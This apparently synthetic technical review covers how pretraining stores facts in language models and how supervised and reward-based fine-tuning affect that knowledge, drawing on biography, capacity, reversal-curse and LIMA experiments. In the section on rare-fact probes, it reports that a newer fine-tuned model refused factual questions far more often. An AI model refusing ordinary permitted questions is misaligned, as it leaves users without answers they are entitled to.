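# How fine-tuning objectives affect knowledge acquired in language model pretraining

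## Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reward-based fine-tuning

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text, and developers train it in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, which produces a base model. Fine-tuning, which many laboratories call post-training, then adjusts the same weights by training the model to imitate example responses or by rewarding it for good ones. Nearly every model the public uses has gone through both stages. Researchers disagree about how fine-tuning affects the knowledge acquired in pretraining, and their arguments depend on what each stage optimises.

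The RLHF Book's lecture slides, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, show how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, continues the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It writes "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush", and goes on to John McCain. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the same prompt to Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned version of that base model, which replies with an answer about the president. Both models produce the right name, but the base model treats the prompt as the start of a document, perhaps a list of office-holders, while the tuned model treats it as a request.

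*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, attributes such behaviour to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions. The contrast has become less sharp since 2022. According to the RLHF Book slides, better data mixtures and "midtraining", a late phase of pretraining on selected data, have made recent base models more flexible.

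### Next-token prediction

A token is a word or a fragment of one, and a model chooses from a fixed vocabulary of them. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens for the early Llama models. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, which are positive and add up to one. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the network again. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model therefore defines a probability for every possible continuation of any prompt, most of which nobody will ever see it produce. The base model's probabilities are called the base distribution.

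The pretraining loss is the average negative log-probability of the token that actually came next:

$$L_{\text{next}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\pi_\theta$ is the probabilities it assigns, $x_t$ is the actual token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. The loss is in nats when the logarithm is natural. A token that the model gave probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats, and one it gave probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6 nats. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, often over 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to the RLHF Book.

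The pretraining loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Suppose 70% of documents continue a passage one way and 30% another. A model that gives the two continuations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61 nats. A model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a higher loss, 0.76 nats, even though it also favours the more common continuation. A good base model therefore keeps some probability on less common continuations, which include obscure facts and common mistakes.

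### Imitating chosen responses

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the loss and changes the text. The training set now consists of prompts $x$ paired with responses $y$ that somebody has chosen as good, and the sum runs over the tokens of the response only:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on their demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, a tiny amount of text compared with the pretraining corpus. A model can also write the responses. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on answers written by a 70-billion-parameter model.

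This loss weights every token of a demonstration equally, whether it is part of a fact, a turn of phrase or a line break. Its gradient is largest on tokens to which the model gives low probability. If a contractor's answer contains a fact that the base model lacks, SFT still raises the probability of stating it. Because probabilities sum to one, making one output more likely makes others less likely, and the loss does not specify which.

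### Rewarding sampled responses

Reward-based fine-tuning needs no model answer to copy. The current model samples a response to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives the response a reward, and the update raises or lowers the response's probability according to its advantage, meaning how much better it scored than the model's responses to that prompt usually do. Suppose the model answers an arithmetic problem four times and gets it right once, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25, so the right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.25. The general rule is the policy gradient ("policy" being the reinforcement-learning word for the model's probabilities over responses):

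$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

$J$ is the expected reward and $A$ is the advantage. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ also appears in the gradient of the SFT loss. Unlike in SFT, the responses are on-policy (the current model has just produced them), and the weight on a response can be negative. If all four attempts at the arithmetic problem fail, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. A response that the model would produce once in a million tries will almost never earn a reward.

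The reward can come from two kinds of source. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a second network, the reward model, which predicts human preferences. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank alternative outputs for about 33,000 prompts, trained a reward model on the rankings, and then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 further prompts that needed no human labels. Chaudhari and colleagues explain that comparisons are usually turned into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is an S-shaped function of the difference between their rewards, $r_A - r_B$. Contractors preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but this is unlikely to be because the smaller model held more facts. Human preference is a poor measure of knowledge,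 so results of this kind are weak evidence of how fine-tuning affects it.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the response, for instance by comparing a number with the known answer or by running code against tests. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, writes a single objective for RLHF and RLVR and lets them differ only in where the reward comes from:

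$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with strength set by $\beta$. This objective has an exact solution, a reweighted version of the reference distribution. The reference is usually the model at the start of reinforcement learning, so if SFT came first, it is not the base model. Lambert reports that developers now often omit the penalty when they train models to reason.

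Three algorithms recur in the experiments.

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) takes several small steps on each batch of sampled responses and clips the update once a token's probability has moved too far from its value at sampling time. It estimates advantages with an additional network that predicts the reward to expect from a partly written response.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) dispenses with that additional network. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average, as in the arithmetic example, usually dividing by the group's standard deviation.
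- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses neither a separate reward model nor, in its basic form, fresh samples. It takes pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other, and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against a reference model.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

The KL in the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes it is

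$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q)$ is the average, over outcomes drawn from $P$, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each outcome is under $P$ than under $Q$. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Because the average is taken over outcomes from $P$, swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the result.

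Take a prompt with two possible continuations, to which the base model gives 0.7 and 0.3 and the tuned model 0.9 and 0.1. The forward KL to the base, KL(base‖tuned), is

$$0.7\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.9} + 0.3\ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.1} \approx 0.154 \text{ nats}$$

The reverse KL to the base, KL(tuned‖base), is

$$0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.7} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.3} \approx 0.116 \text{ nats}$$

The gap between forward and reverse KL is small until the tuned model almost stops producing the second continuation. When the tuned model gives the two continuations probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, forward KL is 1.46 nats and reverse KL is only 0.35. As the second probability approaches zero, forward KL grows without limit, while reverse KL never exceeds 0.36. Forward KL is therefore sensitive to outputs that the base model produced and the tuned model has dropped, while reverse KL is sensitive to outputs that the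 tuned model produces and the base model seldom did. The standard penalty uses reverse KL, so it only weakly discourages the tuned model from losing rare answers.

In this literature, KL can mean distance from the base model or distance from a target that training aims at. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) uses the first meaning, measuring the KL between the fine-tuned model and the base model on the new task. Chen and colleagues use the second when they write that SFT minimises forward KL and reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL. The target for SFT is the distribution the demonstrations come from, and the target for reinforcement learning is the solution of the penalised objective above. Pretraining also has a target in this sense, since Chaudhari and colleagues derive the next-token loss from forward KL to the distribution of the pretraining data.

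The forward KL to the demonstrations and the reverse KL to the base model can move in opposite directions. Suppose again that the base model assigns two continuations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and that they appear in the demonstrations with frequencies of 0.1 and 0.9. Perfect SFT reduces the forward KL to zero but raises the reverse KL from zero to 0.79 nats. Minimising forward KL therefore does not guarantee that the model stays close to the base model.

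### Counting successes over many attempts

KL compares distributions without regard to whether the answers are right. For that, researchers sample a model repeatedly and report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

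$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a programming problem on which 50 of 200 sampled solutions pass the tests. The success rate $p$ is therefore about 0.25, and at least one of ten attempts succeeds about 94% of the time. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that putting a measured success rate straight into the formula $1-(1-p)^k$ gives a slight but consistent underestimate. The usual remedy is to draw $n$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the fraction of all possible sets of $k$ samples that contain at least one correct one, $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. For the programming problem, this raises the estimate from 0.944 to 0.948.

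At large $k$, pass@$k$ measures a model's coverage, the range of problems it can solve given many attempts. If a base model solves a problem on 2% of attempts and its fine-tuned version solves it on 90%, pass@1 rises from 0.02 to 0.9. This looks like a new ability, but pass@256 was already above 0.99 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also make a fact harder to elicit, so that a model that gave the answer nearly every time now gives it once in fifty samples. A test with a single attempt per question would record that fact as lost.

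Some researchers think fine-tuning brings out what the model learned in pretraining, some think it reweights the base model's distribution, and others think it erodes pretrained abilities. They disagree about whether a change in how often a model answers correctly after fine-tuning reflects a change in what the weights contain or only in how readily the model produces the answer.

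## What next-token prediction teaches a model about the world

Next-token prediction over large document collections builds broad knowledge of the world, if knowing a fact means being able to answer the corresponding question correctly. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms*, give this as the most common definition of knowledge for language models. The definition covers only behaviour, so it leaves open whether a model can use the fact when a question puts it in an unfamiliar form, and whether its answers rest on a coherent picture of how the world works. The evidence that models do either is much weaker.

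### Why the loss rewards facts

Suppose a training document contains the sentence "The capital of Chad is N'Djamena". A model that has learned English and learned that a capital city belongs at the end of this sentence might still spread its probability evenly over 200 capitals. If the name were a single token, the model's loss on it would be ln 200, or about 5.3 nats. A model that gives N'Djamena a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1. Closing that gap requires learning which city is Chad's capital, because grammar and style don't distinguish it from the others.

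Knowing a single fact lowers the loss by only about 0.005 nats per token, averaged over a 1,000-token article. But improbable tokens produce the largest gradients, so each sentence that states the fact still pushes the weights towards it, and the web contains many such sentences.

However, the loss does not measure whether a statement is true. Ye and colleagues give the example of the British prime minister. Pages from 2020 name Boris Johnson, pages from 2022 name Rishi Sunak, and pretraining raises the probability of both answers. The model may then give either one more or less at random, or give whichever appears more often in the corpus. This happens because the model learns to match the frequencies in its data, which also affects how well base models are calibrated.

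### How facts accumulate and decay

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, studied how models learn individual facts. They resumed pretraining from intermediate checkpoints of OLMo, an open model with public training data, and added short passages to some batches. The passages described invented things, such as a "Zorgon-Calidus government" on Mars, which the model could not have seen before. They then tracked the log-probability of the correct ending for 1,800 test sentences. Some of these repeated a passage's wording, some paraphrased it, and some required the model to combine several of its sentences.

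Each time a passage appeared, the log-probability of the correct endings jumped, most for the exact wording and least for the combinations, then fell as training moved on to other text. The remaining share of the gain fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the model lost about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. When a passage appeared again, the new gain added to whatever remained of the old ones. The model therefore starts to produce a fact once enough of these small, partly decayed gains have built up in its weights.

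Ten identical copies of a passage produced larger initial gains than ten paraphrases, but the gains from copies faded faster, and the two were about equal by the end of the run. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion one, but a checkpoint that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from each exposure than one that had trained on 170 billion. This suggests that a model does not get better at learning facts as it trains on more text. Chang and colleagues suggest that larger corpora help because they repeat more facts often enough for the model to retain them.

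Chang and colleagues also conclude that the gains from repeated exposures to a rare fact never accumulate if each gain vanishes before the next exposure, however long pretraining lasts. They call the longest interval between exposures that still lets gains accumulate the "learnability threshold". This is a plausible explanation of why models do badly on obscure facts, but it relies on extrapolation. They estimated the threshold by extending their fitted lines to the point where the gain would reach zero, and they expect the true threshold to vary, for instance with the number of related facts in the corpus.

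### Memorised text and usable facts

Models can also recite their training text. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that models reproduce more of it word for word when the model is larger, when the text occurs more often in the corpus, and when the prompt quotes more of it. In an experiment in *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed that a model can recite a text and still know almost nothing of what is in it.

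Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. A program turned these into six-sentence biographies, using about 50 templates for each sentence. They pretrained small models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on questions about the other half. The biographies were the only possible source of the test answers, whereas a model trained on the web may have already seen the test questions.

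In the basic version, each person had one biography, with the sentences always in the same order. The models memorised the text and could predict the first token of each attribute with more than 99% accuracy. After fine-tuning, they answered questions about the first half of the people almost perfectly but averaged only 9.7% accuracy on the other half. For that second half, they got a third of the birth dates right and did poorly on everything else. A 682-million-parameter model trained on each person's biography 1,350 times also failed under every fine-tuning setting that Allen-Zhu and Li tried.

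Accuracy on the held-out half rose to 96.6% when the pretraining text included five biographies per person, with different wordings and sentence orders. It was 41% with five wordings in a fixed sentence order, and 70% with the same six sentences in five different orders.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read a person's attributes from the model's internal activations at successive points in a biography. In the one-biography models, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy rose to 100%. These models had learned something like "the person born on this date, in this city, who studied this subject at this university, works at Meta". In the models trained on varied biographies, classifiers could identify nearly all six attributes before the text stated any of them, which means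 the facts were tied to the person's name. A question supplies little besides the name, so only the second kind of storage helps the model answer it.

This also explains why later question-and-answer training could not fix the problem. Fine-tuning taught the models to look up an attribute from a name, but for most people the weights held no link between the two. LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, did only slightly better than full fine-tuning, which suggests that overwriting of the biographies was not the main cause.

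Mixing the questions into pretraining worked much better. Models trained on the biographies and question-answer pairs together correctly answered 86.6% of questions about people who appeared only in the biographies, even with one biography per person. With more natural biographies, written by a Llama model, they answered 77.7% correctly. The models first learned the answers in the question data and only later connected them with the biographies. Questions made up 80% of the entries in this mixture, a far larger share than in any normal corpus. Allen-Zhu and Li note that about 2% of Llama's training tokens came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The experiment is good evidence that the timing of such data matters, but we can't infer much from it about how much of this data a real model needs.

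In the training data of real models, most famous facts resemble the five-biography condition or better, because the web describes well-known people and places in hundreds of ways. A fact that only two pages mention, in the same words, is closer to the one-biography condition. Even for such facts, accuracy should be higher than 9.7%, because Allen-Zhu and Li found that giving varied biographies to some of the people also raised accuracy on the rest. Their fine-tuning consisted only of imitating answers, so reward training might still recover some hidden facts. The experiment does show that a wrong answer from a fine-tuned model can originate in pretraining.

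Invented biographies contain very simple knowledge. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* on 36 real documents (computer science papers, American court opinions and medical case reports), all too recent for OLMo-2 to have seen. They continued pretraining on the original documents, on paraphrases, or on "auxiliary views" (the same content rewritten as a blog post, a textbook passage and a set of questions and answers). Every condition used the same number of tokens.

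In the version closest to ordinary pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 34.3% on multiple-choice questions about stated facts before this training. Training on the original text raised the score to 37.2%, nine paraphrases raised it to 37.5%, and the auxiliary views alone raised it to 42.3%. On questions that required an inference, the auxiliary views raised the score from 41.3% to 50.9%, while the originals and paraphrases barely changed it. Yet the model trained only on auxiliary views gave a lower probability to the documents' own phrases than the model trained on the originals. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same gap between reproducing a text and answering questions about it, and here it appears with real documents and much larger models. The benefit of auxiliary views was slight at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size up to 32 billion. Still, the gains are modest, and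 42.3% is a low score for material that the model had just been trained on intensively.

### How much a parameter can hold

If pretraining stores facts in weights, there must be a limit to how many fit. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, used the same kind of biographies to measure this limit in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Picking one university out of 300 takes about 8.2 bits, and one person's full set of details takes 47.6. A model's average loss does not measure how many bits it has stored, because most words in a biography carry no facts. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore added up the loss on names and attributes alone and used it to calculate the minimum amount of information the weights must contain.

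After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. This was true for models from 1 million to 500 million parameters, deep or shallow, and rounding the weights from 16 bits to 8 after training made almost no difference. After 100 exposures, the figure was about 1 bit. An exposure is one appearance of a fact in any wording, so a single pass over the web can expose a model to a famous fact a million times. When the training text was varied, the models could use nearly all of the stored facts to answer questions.

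At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, enough for the details of about 290 million such people if their names took up no capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li believe this exceeds the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. They estimate that those sources contain at most 20.5 billion words, so the comparison assumes less than 0.7 bits of distinct knowledge per word. That assumption is a guess, and the capacity estimate for the 7-billion-parameter model is extrapolated from models less than a tenth its size.

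Real corpora also contain a lot of text with nothing worth learning. To simulate this, Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of the training tokens with biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. The table shows their results converted to bits per parameter and scaled to 7 billion parameters.

| Training text | Exposures to each useful fact | Bits per parameter | Useful facts in a 7-billion-parameter model |
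|---|---|---|---|
| Useful facts only | 1,000 | 2 | 14 billion bits |
| Useful facts only | 100 | 1 | 7 billion bits |
| Seven-eighths junk | 100 | about 0.05 | 0.35 billion bits |
| Seven-eighths junk | 300 | about 0.33 | 2.3 billion bits |
| Seven-eighths junk | 1,000 | about 0.77 | 5.4 billion bits |
| Seven-eighths junk, useful text marked | 100 | about 0.5 | 3.5 billion bits |

When the model saw each useful fact 100 times, adding junk text cut the number of useful facts it learned by a factor of 20. It had seen those facts equally often without the junk, so the junk caused the loss. Putting a special token at the start of every useful biography, much as a web address might appear at the top of a page, cut the loss to a factor of two. Junk about only 1,000 people, repeated endlessly, did no harm. An endless supply of new, unlearnable detail seems to crowd out the useful facts.

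*How much can language models memorize?* estimates a higher capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, or 25 billion bits for the 7-billion model. It distinguishes what a model memorises about its particular training set from what it learns about the process that generated the data, and measures capacity on data that a model can only memorise. Its estimate comes from hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters. The two figures can be reconciled because the 3.6 bits measure raw storage of data, whereas the 2 bits measure facts that a model has extracted from English sentences. The lower figure is the better guide to how much knowledge a model can use. The paper also reports that models memorise until their capacity is full, after which memorisation of individual examples declines and generalisation begins.

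### Rare facts as a measure of size

A limit on storage should limit how many obscure facts a large model knows. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested this with 1,400 questions in seven tiers, ranging from facts that nearly any model can supply to the founding years of little-known institutions and the specialities of computer scientists with few citations. A model must have stored the obscure facts to answer correctly, because it can't work them out by reasoning.

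Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy on factual questions rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, and size accounted for 91% of the variation. Part of that fit comes from the test's design, because Li assigned questions to tiers according to which of six models of increasing size could answer them, and dropped those that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. Better training methods have quickly improved small models' scores on reasoning tests, but among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models knew no more facts for their size than older ones.

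Li mainly wanted to estimate the sizes of models whose developers don't disclose them. The estimates are rough, with a 90% range from about a third to about three times the central figure. On the rarest tier, the strongest models Li tested got about 22% to 28% right, and Li attributes part of this to lucky guesses and to questions that were too easy for their tier. Even very large models' long-tail knowledge is therefore far from complete.

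Nearly all the models Li tested had been fine-tuned. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5%, while version 4.8 scored 61.9%. Li does not think the later model had lost that many facts. It refused to answer far more often, and the test counts refusals as failures. Nemotron-70B, which NVIDIA trained with heavy RLHF, scored as well as a typical model of about 490 billion parameters. Letting models reason before they answered helped in 18 of 30 comparisons, mostly on moderately hard questions, but had no effect on the rarest tier. One would expect this if reasoning helps models retrieve stored facts but cannot supply missing ones. A score on a factual test therefore reflects both what a model stored in pretraining and how fine-tuning taught it to respond, and Li's test cannot fully separate the two.

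### Facts learned in one direction

A model that has learned to complete "The capital of Chad is" may be unable to complete "N'Djamena is the capital of". Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse. It affects relations learned from text that states them in only one direction, so widely discussed facts are often unaffected.

A fair test of whether a model can reverse a fact must use a valid inverse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names in a sentence does not always produce one. If A is B's parent, then B is A's child, and a model that concluded that B is A's parent would be making a different mistake. Models still fail when the inverse is stated correctly. According to Ye and colleagues, this happens because minimizing the loss on "A is B" adds information about B to the model's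 representation of A but leaves the representation of B unchanged. The same models easily reverse the statement when it is in the prompt, so they can make the inference but do not make it during pretraining.

Many researchers have considered this problem a built-in limit of models that predict text from left to right. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) attributes part of it to the training objective, which does not favor either direction of text. Models trained on fully reversed text can learn about as well as ordinary ones. Masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in gaps anywhere in a text, are less affected.

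Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* that left-to-right prediction can at least partly overcome this limit when the training data encourage reversal. When they fine-tuned a pretrained 1-billion-parameter model on facts stated in one direction, it answered almost none of the reversed questions. After they changed the recipe for the training data, it answered half of them. They also proved that a one-layer transformer can overcome the limit with the new recipe.

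A related weakness appears when researchers edit a fact directly into a model's weights. Ye and colleagues cite a method that led Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, to give the edited fact correctly 99.7% of the time, but to answer only 6.9% of questions correctly when they combined that fact with others. For example, a model edited to say that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft will repeat that claim, but will rarely name Jobs's college when asked where Microsoft's founder studied. Editing is a much cruder intervention than pretraining, so this is only indirect evidence about how models connect the facts they learn in pretraining.

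### Whether good predictions require a model of the world

Some researchers think that prediction teaches a model much more than separate facts. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) argues that next-token prediction may implicitly teach a model how actions and events lead to one another if the data is varied enough, and *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes language models as a standard example of an implicit world model. This extends the reasoning in the Chad example, since text about falling cups and failed negotiations is easier to predict for a model that represents how cups and negotiators behave.

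Some practical evidence supports this. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes WebDreamer, a system in which a language model predicts in words what each possible click on a web page would do before choosing one. WebDreamer did substantially better on a web-navigation benchmark than systems that reacted without predicting outcomes. The survey also reports that the predictions get much less accurate as the simulated sequence gets longer.

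The best-known laboratory evidence comes from the board game Othello. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer only on lists of moves and found that simple classifiers could recover the position of the pieces from its activations. They and others argued that these representations of the board influence the moves the model predicts. If so, the model learned to represent the state of the game from move sequences alone.

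*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits has also learned the mechanics behind them. Kepler could predict where the planets would be, and Newton later found the law of force that explains why. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted them accurately, even for solar systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples to output the gravitational force at each point. A model that had learned something like Newton's mechanics should have done this easily. Instead, the transformer predicted the forces poorly, and the formula that best fitted its predictions made no physical sense and changed with the set of solar systems used. The transformer had apparently learned a collection of shortcuts that worked for predicting orbits.

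They applied the same idea to Othello, fine-tuning models on many small artificial tasks and checking which positions the models treated as alike. The models tended to group positions that allowed the same next moves, even when the boards were different. This grouping is reasonable for a model trained only to predict the next move, but it falls short of tracking the board.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) tests whether chess models are sound, meaning that their preferred move is legal after every possible legal sequence of moves. None of the 24 models it trained, each with 86 million parameters, was sound. The model trained with ordinary next-token prediction on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 17% of games when its opponent played the moves the model itself considered most likely, in 67% against random legal moves,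 and in 97% against an opponent that made legal moves chosen to steer it towards errors. In most of the 24 models, the board position that a classifier could read from the activations had no causal effect on the choice of the next move.

Soundness is a strict standard because a model fails it by making one illegal move in any possible game, and many people who understand chess would fail it too. The result about causes does more to weaken the case that next-token prediction teaches a model about the world, because much of that case relies on decoding board states from activations. This result conflicts with what other researchers concluded about Othello, possibly because the games or the training data differ.

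These experiments use small transformers trained on a single kind of sequence. Unlike the orbit model, a general language model has also been trained on text that states Newton's law, although the biography experiments show that a model can recite a sentence without being able to use its content. The evidence suggests that general models store many facts and useful regularities about how events unfold, but it does not yet show that a single consistent model of the world underlies them. This matters for fine-tuning because Vafa and colleagues found that models that did better on their test also did better after fine-tuning on new tasks that depended on the same underlying state. Two base models that predict equally well may therefore respond quite differently to the same fine-tuning data.

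## The view that fine-tuning brings out what pretraining stored

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, fine-tuning makes the model favour a helpful reply over other ways of continuing a question, but the content of the reply comes from pretraining.

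### The LIMA experiment

If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough for fine-tuning, since they only have to show the model a format. To test this, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and responses, with no reinforcement learning. They chose 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and took the other 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts covered many subjects, but the responses all had the tone of a helpful assistant.

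Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's response as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model that had gone through RLHF. LIMA also did better than a version of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

Further tests suggested that the number of examples mattered little. In a 7-billion-parameter model, using up to 16 times as many examples did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of the responses, but filtering the examples for quality did. LIMA's training set contained no conversations, and in six of ten trial conversations the model failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. Adding 30 dialogues to the training set raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues are too few to teach a model to converse from scratch,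 so LIMA probably already had most of the ability.

The 43% in the comparison with GPT-4 includes ties, and the workers preferred GPT-4's response in the other 57%, so the result is less impressive than it looks. The comparison also measured preference rather than knowledge, as the InstructGPT comparison did. LIMA is good evidence that 1,000 examples can teach a format, but weak evidence about where a model's knowledge comes from.

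### Few examples, few parameters, or only a prompt

Mathematics is a harder test than conversation because an answer's tone doesn't affect whether it is correct. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 817 problems with detailed worked solutions. It scored 57.1% on AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, and 94.8% on MATH, an easier set of competition problems. Earlier models fine-tuned on about 100 times as much data had scored 6.5% on AIME and 59.2% on MATH.

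Ye, Huang and colleagues expect so few examples to be enough only where pretraining has covered the subject thoroughly. They point out that Llama 3 was trained on 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical reasoning, about twice as many tokens as Llama 2 was trained on in total. They also picked the 817 problems from tens of millions of candidates, discarding those that existing reasoning models solved too easily, so a small training set can still take a lot of work to build.

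Other researchers count how many numbers fine-tuning has to change. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze a model's weights and added a correction built from fixed random matrices. Training set only how much of each matrix to apply, and layers could share settings. With 13 settings (26 bytes), reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. SFT with 13 settings reached 83%. Morris and colleagues think this is because SFT has to fit every token of a demonstration, while a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per sampled answer, and that bit concerns only the task.

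An update of 26 bytes holds at most 208 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies took 47.6 bits per person, so the update could store the details of only about four people. The model must already have known the English and the arithmetic. Morris and colleagues suggest that training mainly changed its style, for instance by making its solutions longer. Part of the gain may also come from the test set-up, since they list a score of 88.2% from another group's evaluation of the same model before this training.

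However, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been trained to follow instructions, so this experiment did not start from a base model. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters to reach the same score, and Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

Some larger updates that are still considered small can store facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) trained LoRA's small additions to the weights on random sequences and measured a capacity of at least 2 bits per added parameter in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The smallest ordinary LoRA for Llama 3 8B has about 3 million parameters. At that rate, it could hold about 6 million bits, enough for the details of more than 100,000 of the invented people if their names took up no space. Fine-tuning may therefore have added knowledge even if it changed less than 1% of a model's parameters.

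Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared a fine-tuned model, Llama-2-7b-chat, with its base model without changing any weights. They had the tuned model answer 1,000 questions, then checked how highly the base model ranked each of the tuned model's tokens, given the same preceding text. The token was the base model's top choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the remaining tokens were stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank", or parts of refusals. The two models mostly agreed on words that carried facts.

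These percentages overstate how similar the models' answers are, because the base model was always given the tuned model's opening words. For example, the tuned model might begin "I cannot" where the base model would have begun "Here are". On its own, the base model would have complied with the request, but after being given "I cannot", it may predict every later token of the refusal.

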